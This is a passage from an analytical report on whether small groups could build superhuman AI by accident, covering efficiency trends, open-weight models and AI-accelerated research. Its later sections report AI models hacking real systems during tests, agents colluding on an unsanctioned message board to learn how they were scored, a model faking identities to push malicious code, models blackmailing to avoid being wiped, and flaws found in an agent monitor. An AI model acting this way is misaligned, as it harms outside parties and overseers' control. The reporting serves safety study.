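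A critic objected that two inefficient models drove Scher's result. Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 are widely thought to have been trained with enormous amounts of compute to make up for weaker methods, so almost any later model looks efficient beside them. When Scher reran the analysis without them, the average fell from 57 to 44, the median stayed at 16, and the critic withdrew the objection. Other problems remain. Developers increasingly tune models to do well on benchmarks, test questions leak into training data, and reasoning models do better partly because they use more computation when they run. Even so, the critic expected the compute needed for one recent level of ability to fall about 13-fold in the next year, not far from Scher's 20-fold.

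Latecomers can also cut their costs through distillation, which means training a small model on a larger model's outputs. One early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the abilities of a larger model, BERT, with 3% of the training compute. That figure leaves out the compute used to train BERT itself, and somebody has to pay for the large model first. Epoch AI points out that distillation makes existing abilities cheaper but doesn't help developers reach higher ones.

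### Gains that grow with scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the inventions that would account for methods becoming 22,000 times as efficient in eleven years. They began with ablations, experiments that measure what a part contributes by removing it or replacing it with an older version. Working with a small language model, they changed one part at a time and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same accuracy.

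Most of the changes made training less than twice as efficient on their own. All the changes together, including the switch from the leading design before 2017 to today's, made it 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Published estimates for better data and two other changes left out of the tests bring the total to about 76, still far short of 22,000.

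Training models of different sizes revealed most of the missing gain. Before 2017 the leading design was the LSTM, which reads text one token at a time and carries forward a running summary. Today's language models use the Transformer, which can look back directly at any earlier token. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times less to reach a better one. Extending the trend to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical training run for a notable model in 2023, gives a factor of 352.

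Until 2022, developers made their models too large for the amount of data they trained on. Correcting this contributed another factor of 3.7 by 2023, and everything else contributed 2.6. Multiplied together, all the gains come to about 3,400, within a factor of seven of the original 22,000.

The Transformer is thus a scale-dependent improvement, meaning that its advantage grows with the size of the training run. Much of the apparent progress since 2017 may have come from using this one invention in ever larger runs. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token and in their accounting need half the compute of an ordinary Transformer. A company that invented nothing and only trained larger and larger models of this kind would seem to improve its methods by 63% a year compared with LSTMs, but not at all compared with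 ordinary Transformers.

The evidence for large runs is indirect. The biggest models in these experiments had 29 million weights, and the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the figure for 2023 extrapolates the trend by a factor of more than 100,000 in compute. The experiments also do not cover anything invented since 2023.

### Progress at a fixed size

A group whose hardware doesn't grow needs to know how fast methods improve for training runs of a fixed size. An earlier version of Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026) estimated a total gain of 155-fold for runs of 10^18 FLOP. The paper spreads the gain over 2012 to 2023, which works out to 1.58-fold a year. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* counts the same gain from 2017 to 2025, and concludes that the compute needed halved every 13 months, or fell 1.9-fold a year. Over either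 period, nearly all of the gain comes from the switch to the Transformer, which a small group today has already made.

One check is a public contest to train NanoGPT, the small model on which METR tested its AI agents, to a fixed accuracy as fast as possible on eight H100s. Gundlach finds that the contest records fit a gain of about 1.6 times a year from 2019 to 2026, with the data held constant. Some of the winning tricks probably work only on models of that size.

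In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) also varied the data. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a published training recipe and a public text collection, then trained models on combinations of the two with up to 10^19 FLOP. Newer data cut the compute needed 12-fold, and newer recipes cut it 3.7-fold. Together, they improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years, again much less than the product of the separate gains.

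Better data may help small builders most. Patel and Han suggest that choosing text carefully matters a lot for a small model, which has little capacity to waste, while a large one can absorb almost anything. The best public collections are also free to download. Patel and Han's experiments don't cover data that companies generate with their own models or pay experts to write, which a small group would find harder to get.

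### Why the figures differ

Byrnes (2026) argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that three well-known estimates of efficiency gains, all around three- or fourfold a year, agree only by coincidence because they describe different things. The estimates are Epoch AI's 2024 figure, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's guess of about fourfold a year, and a finding by Gundlach and others that the computation needed to *run* a model of a given quality falls about threefold a year.

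Following Gundlach, he attributes Epoch AI's figure to the growing size of training runs. Suppose the Transformer's efficiency advantage over the LSTM is ten times larger in a 2025-sized run than in a 2018-sized one. Developers who switched to the Transformer in 2018 and then only increased the size of their runs would appear to have made their methods ten times more efficient in seven years.

He suspects that Amodei's figure counts some gains twice. Suppose a company's chips spend 60% of their time on useful work. It buys more chips, which are harder to keep busy, and the share drops to 40% until its engineers bring it back to 60%. The company might call this a 1.5-fold improvement in methods, but an outsider who also multiplies by the number of new chips counts part of that gain twice. Such improvements also have a limit, since no chip can be busy more than 100% of the time.

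As for running costs, Byrnes thinks they fall mainly because companies distil ever better large models into small ones.

He estimates that, apart from the Transformer and getting its settings right, the core learning methods have improved less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. This excludes gains from better data. He admits that he has never trained a language model and that Amodei knows far more about it. The low figure also suits his wider view that researchers quickly approach the limits of any one approach. He uses that view to help argue that progress will jump suddenly once they find a new one.

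Byrnes checks his account against nanochat, a small open project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Nanochat matches GPT-2's score on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests after three hours of training on eight H100s, which costs $73. Training GPT-2 in 2019 cost about $43,000. Byrnes roughly divides the 600-fold saving into a factor of 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for better learning methods, 2.5 for better use of the chips and 8 for better data. Bhatia estimates that the original GPT-2 run would take 18 days on the same machine. That implies a 144-fold speedup in seven years, or about twofold a year, but the figure is uncertain because OpenAI never said how many times GPT-2 went through its training data.

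### Leaders and followers

The difference between leading and copying is clear across 809 language models from October 2022 to March 2025. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compares their scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic questions, and estimates how much of each score came from training compute, progress shared by all developers, the developer's own techniques and factors specific to the model.

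For the best models, compute explained 80 to 90% of performance. Between early 2023 and late 2024, shared progress made training about 7.5 times as efficient, while the compute used to train the top models grew nearly 5,000-fold. The 5,000-fold figure is probably too high, because the best early model in the comparison is Llama 2 70B, even though GPT-4, which was larger and stronger, was already on sale. But only a very large correction would overturn the result.

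For weaker models, by contrast, the compute needed to reach a modest fixed score fell 50-fold among major developers in a little more than two years, or about 6-fold a year. When Mertens and colleagues included smaller developers, it fell nearly 8,000-fold, or about 60-fold a year. The difference between Ho's and Scher's estimates may therefore depend largely on which followers a researcher counts.

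Some developers were also far better than others at getting results from small runs. Microsoft's models appear to use compute about 60 times as efficiently as those of small developers. One likely reason is that Microsoft trained its Phi models largely on text written by larger models, whose own training compute isn't counted in the figures. Even within one company, models near the top of the range were 41 times as efficient as models near the bottom. A developer can evidently produce a much better model than usual for its size by chance, which slightly strengthens the case that a small group could create superhuman AI by accident. But these models, though surprisingly efficient, were well below the level of the best models.

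### How long eight chips would have to wait

Suppose an ability takes 10^27 FLOP today, about as much as training Astra. Eight H100s provide 10^23 FLOP in a year, so a group with that machine falls short by a factor of 10,000. If the compute needed falls by a factor of *r* each year, the wait is

log(10,000) / log(*r*) years.

A group that could rent a thousand H100s for a year would fall short by a factor of only about 80.

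| Fall in compute per year | Where the rate comes from | Wait with eight H100s | Wait with a thousand H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Roughly what small-scale experiments show | 23 years | 11 years |
| 3 times | Epoch AI's 2024 estimate | 8 years | 4 years |
| 6 times | Ho and colleagues | 5 years | 2.4 years |
| 16 times | Scher's median | 3.3 years | 1.6 years |
| 60 times | Scher's weighted average | 2.2 years | 1.1 years |

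The wait ends when a one-year training run would be enough, so the finished model arrives a year later. Cheaper chips would shorten the wait. Byrnes quotes an estimate from Epoch AI that a dollar buys 30% more computation each year. A group that kept replacing its machine with a new one at the same price would wait about 14 years instead of 23 at the lowest rate, and about seven instead of eight at a threefold annual rate.

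The calculation assumes a constant rate. Scher's figures come from about two years of unusually rapid change, when reasoning models were new, and nobody knows whether the pace will last.

It also assumes that every improvement works in a run of 10^23 FLOP, which is probably the most doubtful step. If most future gains are scale-dependent, a small group will get much less from them than the leaders do. In the limiting model, small runs soon stop benefiting from better methods at all. Some abilities may also require a minimum amount of compute, though Byrnes estimates that a human lifetime of thinking takes about 10^23 FLOP, so the target isn't absurd.

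Finally, the calculation assumes the group already has all the methods and data it needs, and includes only the cost of the final training run. Leading companies keep many of their methods secret. A copier avoids the cost of discovering a method only if someone has published it or if they can work it out from the finished model.

For a group that can distil stronger models and download good data, a 3- to 10-fold yearly fall in the cost of training seems a reasonable guess. At that rate, the group would wait four to eight years with eight chips, or two to four with a thousand. The small-scale experiments suggest that a group without that help would wait one or two decades with eight chips. In either case, the group would gain an ability that Astra, which is not superhuman AI, already has.

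### Running a model that someone else trained

A group that only wants to use a strong model doesn't have to wait for training to get cheaper, because companies give some of their models away. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far these models lag behind the best closed models, whose weights are not public. An open-weight model's lag is the number of days since a closed model first matched its score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November, and the lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model.

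Epoch AI finds that open models have lagged behind the best models by an average of four months since January 2026 on its own index of ability, but the lag depends on the test. In October 2026, Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in cybersecurity. An earlier analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, found a lag of four to six months on benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months on those with secret questions. Developers of open models may be preparing for the public tests, in which case the usual figures understate the lag. Raschka notes that companies may also have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

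These models are still too big for a home computer. Ergo has about 1.1 trillion weights, which take up 550 gigabytes even at four bits each. They would fill more than twenty top gaming cards with 24 gigabytes each, but they fit in the 640 gigabytes of memory on a machine with eight H100s. That machine can therefore run a model that matches the best of six months ago, though it would need thousands of years to train a leading one.

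In August 2025, Epoch AI found that the best models that can run on a single gaming graphics card matched the leading models of six to twelve months earlier. That comparison is now more than a year old. It relied on public benchmarks, so the lag in everyday use was probably longer.

People can do serious harm with a model they downloaded rather than trained. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page describes an October 2026 test in which the model GLM 5.3 produced working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser for roughly $1,000 each. It worked from security fixes that developers had published but users hadn't yet received. But downloading such a model doesn't accidentally create a new level of ability. A large company trained it on purpose, and a closed model with similar scores had usually been in public use for months.

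### Getting there first

Cheaper training doesn't by itself bring a small group closer to the lead, because the leaders can use the same improvements. The leaders' training compute has been growing about fivefold a year. If that continues, a group that stays with eight chips and is behind by a factor of 10,000 in compute today will be behind by a factor of 50,000 in a year, however fast methods improve for everyone.

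The leaders may recently have sped up as well. OpenAI has published figures for how well 13 of its models since GPT-3.5 predict a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the models' errors, on a logarithmic scale, have fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. These figures combine better methods with larger runs, so they don't show how fast the cost of a fixed ability is falling. They also cover only the first stage of training and, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, leave out what models learn afterwards through reinforcement learning, in which developers reward successful answers.

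*gw's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, offers a less dramatic explanation for the jump. By this account, OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up its first-stage training. Once it solved the problem, it could apply two years of ordinary research and a backlog of extra chips at nearly the same time. If that is right, a good part of the jump came from hardware that small groups don't have.

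A small group could most plausibly get ahead by improving an open-weight model. Ho's review cites estimates that a single improvement to the later stages of training often helps as much as using 5 to 30 times as much training compute, and that the step to early reasoning models was equivalent to about ten times as much. If the leaders' compute grows fivefold a year and their methods improve three- to tenfold, three months of their progress is equivalent to only two to three times as much compute. A small group that found an improvement as large as the step to reasoning models, and applied it to Kimi K3.1 Pro, could therefore have the most capable model in the world for a while.

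A small group would still have to pay for the experiments. Forethought thinks that reinforcement learning on reasoning probably works poorly on models below a certain size, since a model must sometimes succeed before developers can reward its successes, so cheap trials on small models might not show that an idea is good. A large company that learned of the improvement could apply it to a stronger starting model within weeks. The small group's model would be superhuman only if the best open-weight models were already one such improvement away from that level. As open-weight models approach that point, the amount of training compute a small group can afford will become less useful for predicting what it could build.

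## Whether builders could cross the line without knowing it

A small group that improved an open-weight model might end up with something more capable than it had planned. Whether the group foresaw or noticed this would depend on how well people can predict a model's abilities before training it and measure them afterwards. Nearly all the evidence comes from large companies, which have far more data and testers than a small group would.

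### Loss is easier to predict than skills

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model's loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. The loss falls smoothly as training compute grows. To a good approximation,

*L* = *E* + *a* / *C*^*b*,

where *L* is the loss, *C* is training compute and *E* is the part that no amount of compute removes. Builders estimate *E*, *a* and *b* from small runs and extend the curve to large ones. An influential OpenAI paper from 2020, which left out *E*, put *b* at about 0.05, so that ten times as much compute cuts the loss by about 11%. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 says that the company predicted the model's final loss from runs with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute.

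Loss is an average over all kinds of text, so no one can tell from a small fall in it which skills a model has gained. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues collected dozens of tasks, some as simple as arithmetic, on which small models did little better than guessing and larger ones suddenly did well. Nobody could have predicted these jumps by extending the small models' scores.

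Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that most of the jumps came from the scoring. Many tests give no credit for an answer with one wrong digit. Suppose that a task has ten steps and that a model gets each one right with the same probability, independently of the others:

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of getting all ten right |
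|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Steady improvement in the left column looks like a sudden jump in the right column. When Schaeffer and colleagues used scores that gave partial credit, the jumps they examined became fairly smooth curves.

Their reply is reassuring only for builders who measure the steps. In the real world, success on the whole task is often what matters, since a model that gets nine of the ten steps of a break-in right doesn't get in. A company that tracks each step will see the ability coming, but a hobbyist who just tries the whole task now and then, and sees it fail each time, may have no warning.

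Kaplan notes that loss can forecast a model's strength at the end of pretraining, but more recent surprises have come from the reinforcement learning that follows. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly equal losses but capability scores of 127 and 149. The scores are apparently on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where about 20 points separate Claude Sonnet 3.5 from GPT-5. Much of o3's gain came from reinforcement learning.

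Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses in OpenAI's own record, although the company released them almost three years apart. Someone who watched only the loss would have missed most of what OpenAI achieved between 2023 and late 2025. When OpenAI published the record, Yudkowsky commented that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

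Broad scores are easier to forecast than particular skills. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of AI ability and tested how well each predicted later results, mainly up to six months ahead. For three of the measures, the best forecasts came from two straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The reasoning line started higher and rose two to three times as fast.

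Nobody could have drawn the second line before there were any reasoning models. Forecasts from past scores work while builders keep using the same methods, and they fail when somebody finds a new one. This limitation is serious here because the small-group claim is about new methods. In the version of Byrnes's scenario where one training run starts out unimpressive and ends up superhuman, the builders would have no earlier models of the same kind to compare it with. They could train smaller versions first and plot their own curve, but they would still have to guess which point on it was dangerous.

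Epoch AI's fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, and developers haven't concentrated on training models for these conditions. The result is tentative because there was only about a year of data from before reasoning models. But it suggests that a model's apparent progress depends a good deal on the tools and attempts that testers allow, and that a group testing its system under tight limits could badly underestimate its abilities.

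### How much AI is speeding up AI research

Faster progress gives builders less time to notice a surprise. If a company tests its models thoroughly every six months and its pace of improvement doubles, each round of tests has to cover what used to be a year's progress.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the most detailed evidence on the current pace. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not be surprised if the true multiple was closer to 1.3 or 3. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving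 Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the work.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though it found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help.

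Readers can't verify much of this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't on the project, argues that researchers must be working much more than twice as fast. Her reasoning has three steps:

1. Progress comes from better methods and from more training compute. If the two used to contribute equally and compute keeps growing at the old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the total, since 1 + 3 is twice 1 + 1. She uses a range of two to three.
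2. Finding better methods takes both labour and computers for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing doesn't change, labour has to increase by the square of the speed-up, or four- to ninefold.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the increase in labour now has to be higher still, perhaps tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold gain from the company's internal models, which is close to her figure. But in May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report and warned that such surveys are poorly calibrated and that the company's survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. Kwa (2026) uses the amount of code written, which is easier to count. Anthropic's contributors added eight times as much code per day to its products and tools in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. If the quality of each line hasn't changed, standard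 economic models imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's output. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree, and the assumption about quality is a large one because AI can easily write long-winded code.

The doubling may also have a more ordinary explanation. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a long-running thread by a pseudonymous author, points out in a comment added after METR's assessment that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Coding agents were then too weak to explain the speedup. Anthropic's progress doubled in speed only in late 2025, perhaps because it got the benefit of large-scale reinforcement learning a year later. On this view, each company sped up once, and neither should be expected to keep accelerating.

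OpenAI's loss record can't have the same explanation, because loss leaves out reinforcement learning. By Cotra and Denain's fit, the logarithm of the models' perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model has to choose from. If the logarithms are natural, perplexity used to fall by 2% a year and now falls by 14%. But this record has its own ordinary explanation, which is that two years of delayed pretraining work yielded results all at the same time. gw adds that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the model released around the time the decline sped up in much the same way. The philosopher Toby Ord has also suggested that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI admits that its sample of code was small.

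By contrast, Google DeepMind reported in October that AI had automated some components of its research but had not significantly accelerated it from end to end. This finding appears in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), its safety report on a model of that name. The news site Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) that the company's internal index of ability had risen at a steady rate. AI wrote most of its production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

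A month later, the head of the same company, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two statements may be compatible. If research gets harder as the easy ideas run out, as Naam believes, AI could be doing much of the work while the overall pace stays the same. Or the company may have changed its mind, or Kavukcuoglu may have used the term loosely.

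The speed-up at Anthropic is likely real, and AI probably caused much of it, but the evidence leaves open whether it will continue. It surprised well-informed people. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that METR's figures put the AI-driven part of the acceleration five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*, a scenario that many readers had thought too fast. These researchers, some of whom wrote *AI 2027*, also found this level of acceleration very unexpected.

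### A threshold that Anthropic may already have passed

Anthropic's safety policy defines one line the company doesn't want to cross unknowingly. Under the policy, AI has "dramatically accelerated" progress if the company observes or expects its models to be improving at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause.

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic described a considerable speed-up from AI, but less than a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below 2x, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also called it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2x. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97x from one of the company's leading indicators.

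METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic said in its filing to sell shares that it might be about to meet the "dramatic acceleration" definition, and Cotra thinks it already has.

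So a company with thousands of internal measurements, a threshold it had written itself and outside evaluators on site could not say with confidence whether it had crossed the line. One reason is that nobody can observe how fast the research would have gone without AI. Another is that the tests are becoming less informative. METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, describe the relevant abilities as getting harder to measure, and scores on Anthropic's own benchmarks are increasingly close to the maximum.

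This is good evidence that builders can lose track of a gradual change, but weaker evidence that they could overlook superhuman AI. Nobody would see the difference between an acceleration of 1.97 and one of 2.03. But builders would notice a system better than the best people at nearly all intellectual work the first time they gave it a hard enough problem, unless it hid its ability or they never tried. The greater risk is probably that they would recognise the system only after giving it tools, an internet connection and several weeks of work.

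Outsiders would know even less. Mowshowitz says one could argue from Anthropic's public models alone that progress had jumped once, with the model Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. The case for a lasting acceleration became much stronger when METR included models that the company hadn't released. A small group has no outside evaluators and no obligation to let any in, so outsiders would probably learn what it had made only if it told them.

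A small group does have one advantage over Anthropic. Tests that are too easy for the leaders' models would still work on its system, which would be less capable than those models for most of its development. If somebody thought it worth checking, the group could download such tests, run them in an afternoon, and learn that its supposed toy was now as good as a commercial model.

### Renting researchers

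Renting an AI model can give a small team more labour, but not the computers it needs for experiments. Anyone can rent a model nearly as good as the ones Anthropic's researchers use. If AI has multiplied the labour of each of those researchers by ten, a team of ten people with the same tools might have the labour of a hundred.

The simple model in Cotra's second step shows how much this matters. It assumes that

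research output = √(labour × computing for experiments).

As an illustration, a company with 1,000 researchers and a million chips has 100 times the labour and 1,000 times the computing power of a group of ten people with 1,000 chips. Its output is therefore √(100 × 1,000), or about 316, times as large. If AI makes everyone ten times as productive, the ratio stays at 316. For the group to match a company that used no AI, agents would have to multiply the group's labour 100,000-fold.

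This comparison understates small groups' chances. A small group doesn't have to match a company's whole output, because one important discovery would be enough. There may also be hundreds of such groups, and 316 of them would match the company's output if they never duplicated each other's work. They would duplicate a great deal of it, but one of them might still find something first. Any particular group is less likely to do so, and a method that helps only in large runs would be of little use to the small group that discovered it.

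Some economists expected a shortage of computing to stop AI labour from speeding up research much. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks Anthropic's doubling rules out the strongest versions of that view. He still considers it plausible that the shortage will slow research later, or that progress depends on methods that only work at ever larger scales. METR found no obvious bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration over the next year (Lorica, 2026, in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). But both judgements are about a company with some of the world's largest data centres, and a group with a thousand chips would run short of computing much earlier.

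The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gives the best argument on the other side, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026). He thinks current models are especially good at connecting known ideas from different fields and at trying things very persistently, and that AI research consists mostly of doing this. He cites the AI researcher Sholto Douglas's view that someone could have invented the Transformer two years earlier, since many researchers had already identified attention, its central mechanism, as a promising way to process long texts. If similar overlooked combinations remain in the literature, an agent could propose them as easily for a hobbyist as for Google, though the hobbyist would then have to find out which ones worked.

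In most cases, 70 to 90% of the money in METR's NanoGPT experiment went on running the AI agents' experiments, and the rest went on thinking of them, although METR believes a better set-up would have wasted less. Agents using GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 reported gains that disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. Agents using the newer GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real but modest improvements. Results are improving, and this is one of the cheapest kinds of AI research, with training runs that last less than two minutes.

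Agents aren't cheap either when people use them as heavily as the companies do. Patel cites OpenAI's figures for the 10% of its researchers who use AI most. Their use of coding agents rose from about $1,000 a day each at the start of summer 2026 to over $7,000 by the end of August. Ten people using agents at that rate for 250 working days would spend $17.5 million, more than the roughly $14 million that chips would cost for the whole brain-scale project considered earlier. The companies also have access to stronger models than they sell. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's loose estimate that they use AI with about 10,000 times as much computing as ordinary customers do.

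Some start-ups, however, have rich backers. One is Richard Socher's company Recursive, which exists to build AI that improves itself. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Richard Socher's startup is teaching AI to build itself* that investors put in $650 million. At $2 an hour for each chip, that would rent about 37,000 H100s for a year. Running at 40% of their rated speed, the chips would perform nearly 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If the company paid no salaries and made no mistakes, it could afford about half of one GPT-6 Astra run. If a tenth of the computing went to the final run, as at OpenAI, the model would have about twice the training compute of GPT-4.

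So far Recursive has released only Flint, an open coding model with 40 billion weights that Socher says people can run on their laptops. He thinks fears of runaway self-improvement are overblown, partly because "you still need compute, you still need to feed it". His view carries some weight because he has strong commercial reasons to make the process sound powerful, though he also has a reason to make it sound safe. Whether or not he is right, a company that raises hundreds of millions of dollars to build self-improving AI almost certainly knows what it is trying to build, though it could misjudge how far its system has got.

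Automated research may still make accidental gains in ability more likely, because it lets people improve systems without understanding the changes. According to Anthropic's figures, Claude "leads" over 26% of the company's AI research work, up from under 1% in February 2026. Someone who tries twenty changes by hand usually knows what each was for, but someone who leaves agents running overnight gets a better score and a list of changes they may not read. As more groups work this way, more of them will own systems whose improvements they can't explain. That doesn't make the systems superhuman, but it removes one way builders used to notice that something odd had happened.

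### Break-ins during tests

In the remaining kind of accident, builders know what their system is capable of but wrongly predict how it will behave. Accidents of this kind happened at large companies in 2026.

Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration gave them internet access. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

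The company's staff were therefore wrong about both what the test environment was connected to and how the models would respond to signs that the targets were real. Either error alone would have been harmless, because a sealed environment would have contained a reckless model, and a more careful model would have stopped as the evidence accumulated. Companies often rely on several safeguards because they don't expect them all to fail at once, and these cases show how an ordinary mistake in setting up a computer can remove one without anybody noticing.

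Other builders had similar trouble. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI later drew on the incident in its tests of Astra. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. CNN reported in August that Meta had confirmed a break-in by one of its models during a test, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had got into three companies' systems.

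Bot Mutiny also describes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which, according to Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 invented fake identities to press the maintainer of a real software project into approving malicious code. The institute says its investigations have found no evidence of real-world harm. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks probing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents and found vulnerabilities in it. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its live systems.

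None of these builders were surprised that their models could hack, since they were running the tests to find out how well the models could do it. The cases don't measure how often models misbehave, because nothing happened in what was probably a very large number of other test runs. They do show that money and skilled staff don't reliably prevent this kind of misjudgement, and that several companies can make much the same mistake within a few months of each other.

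The incidents aren't evidence that a small group would do worse, though it may, since it would have fewer people to check the set-up and read the logs. Large companies deliberately test their strongest models on hacking, with thousands of agents at a time, so they have far more opportunities for this sort of accident than a hobbyist does. Lawyers, journalists and evaluators also make it hard for them to keep accidents quiet. Most publicly known incidents would therefore come from large companies even if small groups were more careless.

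The most important difference is probably how the models get internet access. Anthropic's models reached the internet because someone misconfigured a test. Someone who downloads a model to write code or answer email normally connects it to the internet on purpose, since it would be of little use otherwise. In Socher's example, an AI told to raise a company's customer satisfaction score might build a million bots to call the service line and leave perfect ratings. When told that the ratings must come from real customers, it offers each caller a $1,000 gift certificate. A mistake in the instructions could be enough for a system like that to do damage, even if its network access were set up as intended.

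## Whether lessons from weaker systems carry over

After their models broke into outside systems in 2026, the companies could study what had gone wrong and train later models differently. People who think there is only one chance to get alignment right accept that such lessons are real, but doubt they will be enough for a system that could overpower humanity. Experiments can settle part of this disagreement.

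If a model lies about its work in some situation, its developers can train it on that situation until it stops, but this is poor evidence of how it will behave in situations they haven't thought of. They get better evidence by settling on a training method with one kind of case or model and then trying it, unchanged, on a very different case or a much stronger model. Success is better evidence the more the new case or model differs from the original.

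Most of the evidence is about whether lessons carry over to new situations, because researchers can easily set those up. Whether lessons carry over to stronger models is closer to what the one-try argument is about, but researchers can only test models that exist.

### Near-copies of a test, or reasons

In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from across the industry sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model that handles email learns that a man called Kyle is about to wipe it and that he is having an affair. Some models threatened to reveal the affair.

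*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic looked for training that would prevent this. The main subject was Claude Sonnet 4, which finished pretraining before Anthropic published the dilemmas, so its pretraining data couldn't have covered them. In three tests, it had the chance to commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, and it did so 22% of the time on average.

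The researchers first had Claude write dilemmas much like the tests, and trained the model on about 10,000 examples in which it refused to misbehave. This lowered the rate of misbehavior only to 15%. Next, they generated new answers with an added instruction to think about ethics and openness, and deleted the instruction before training. The model still refused in these examples, but it usually explained why, and training on them lowered the rate to about 3%.

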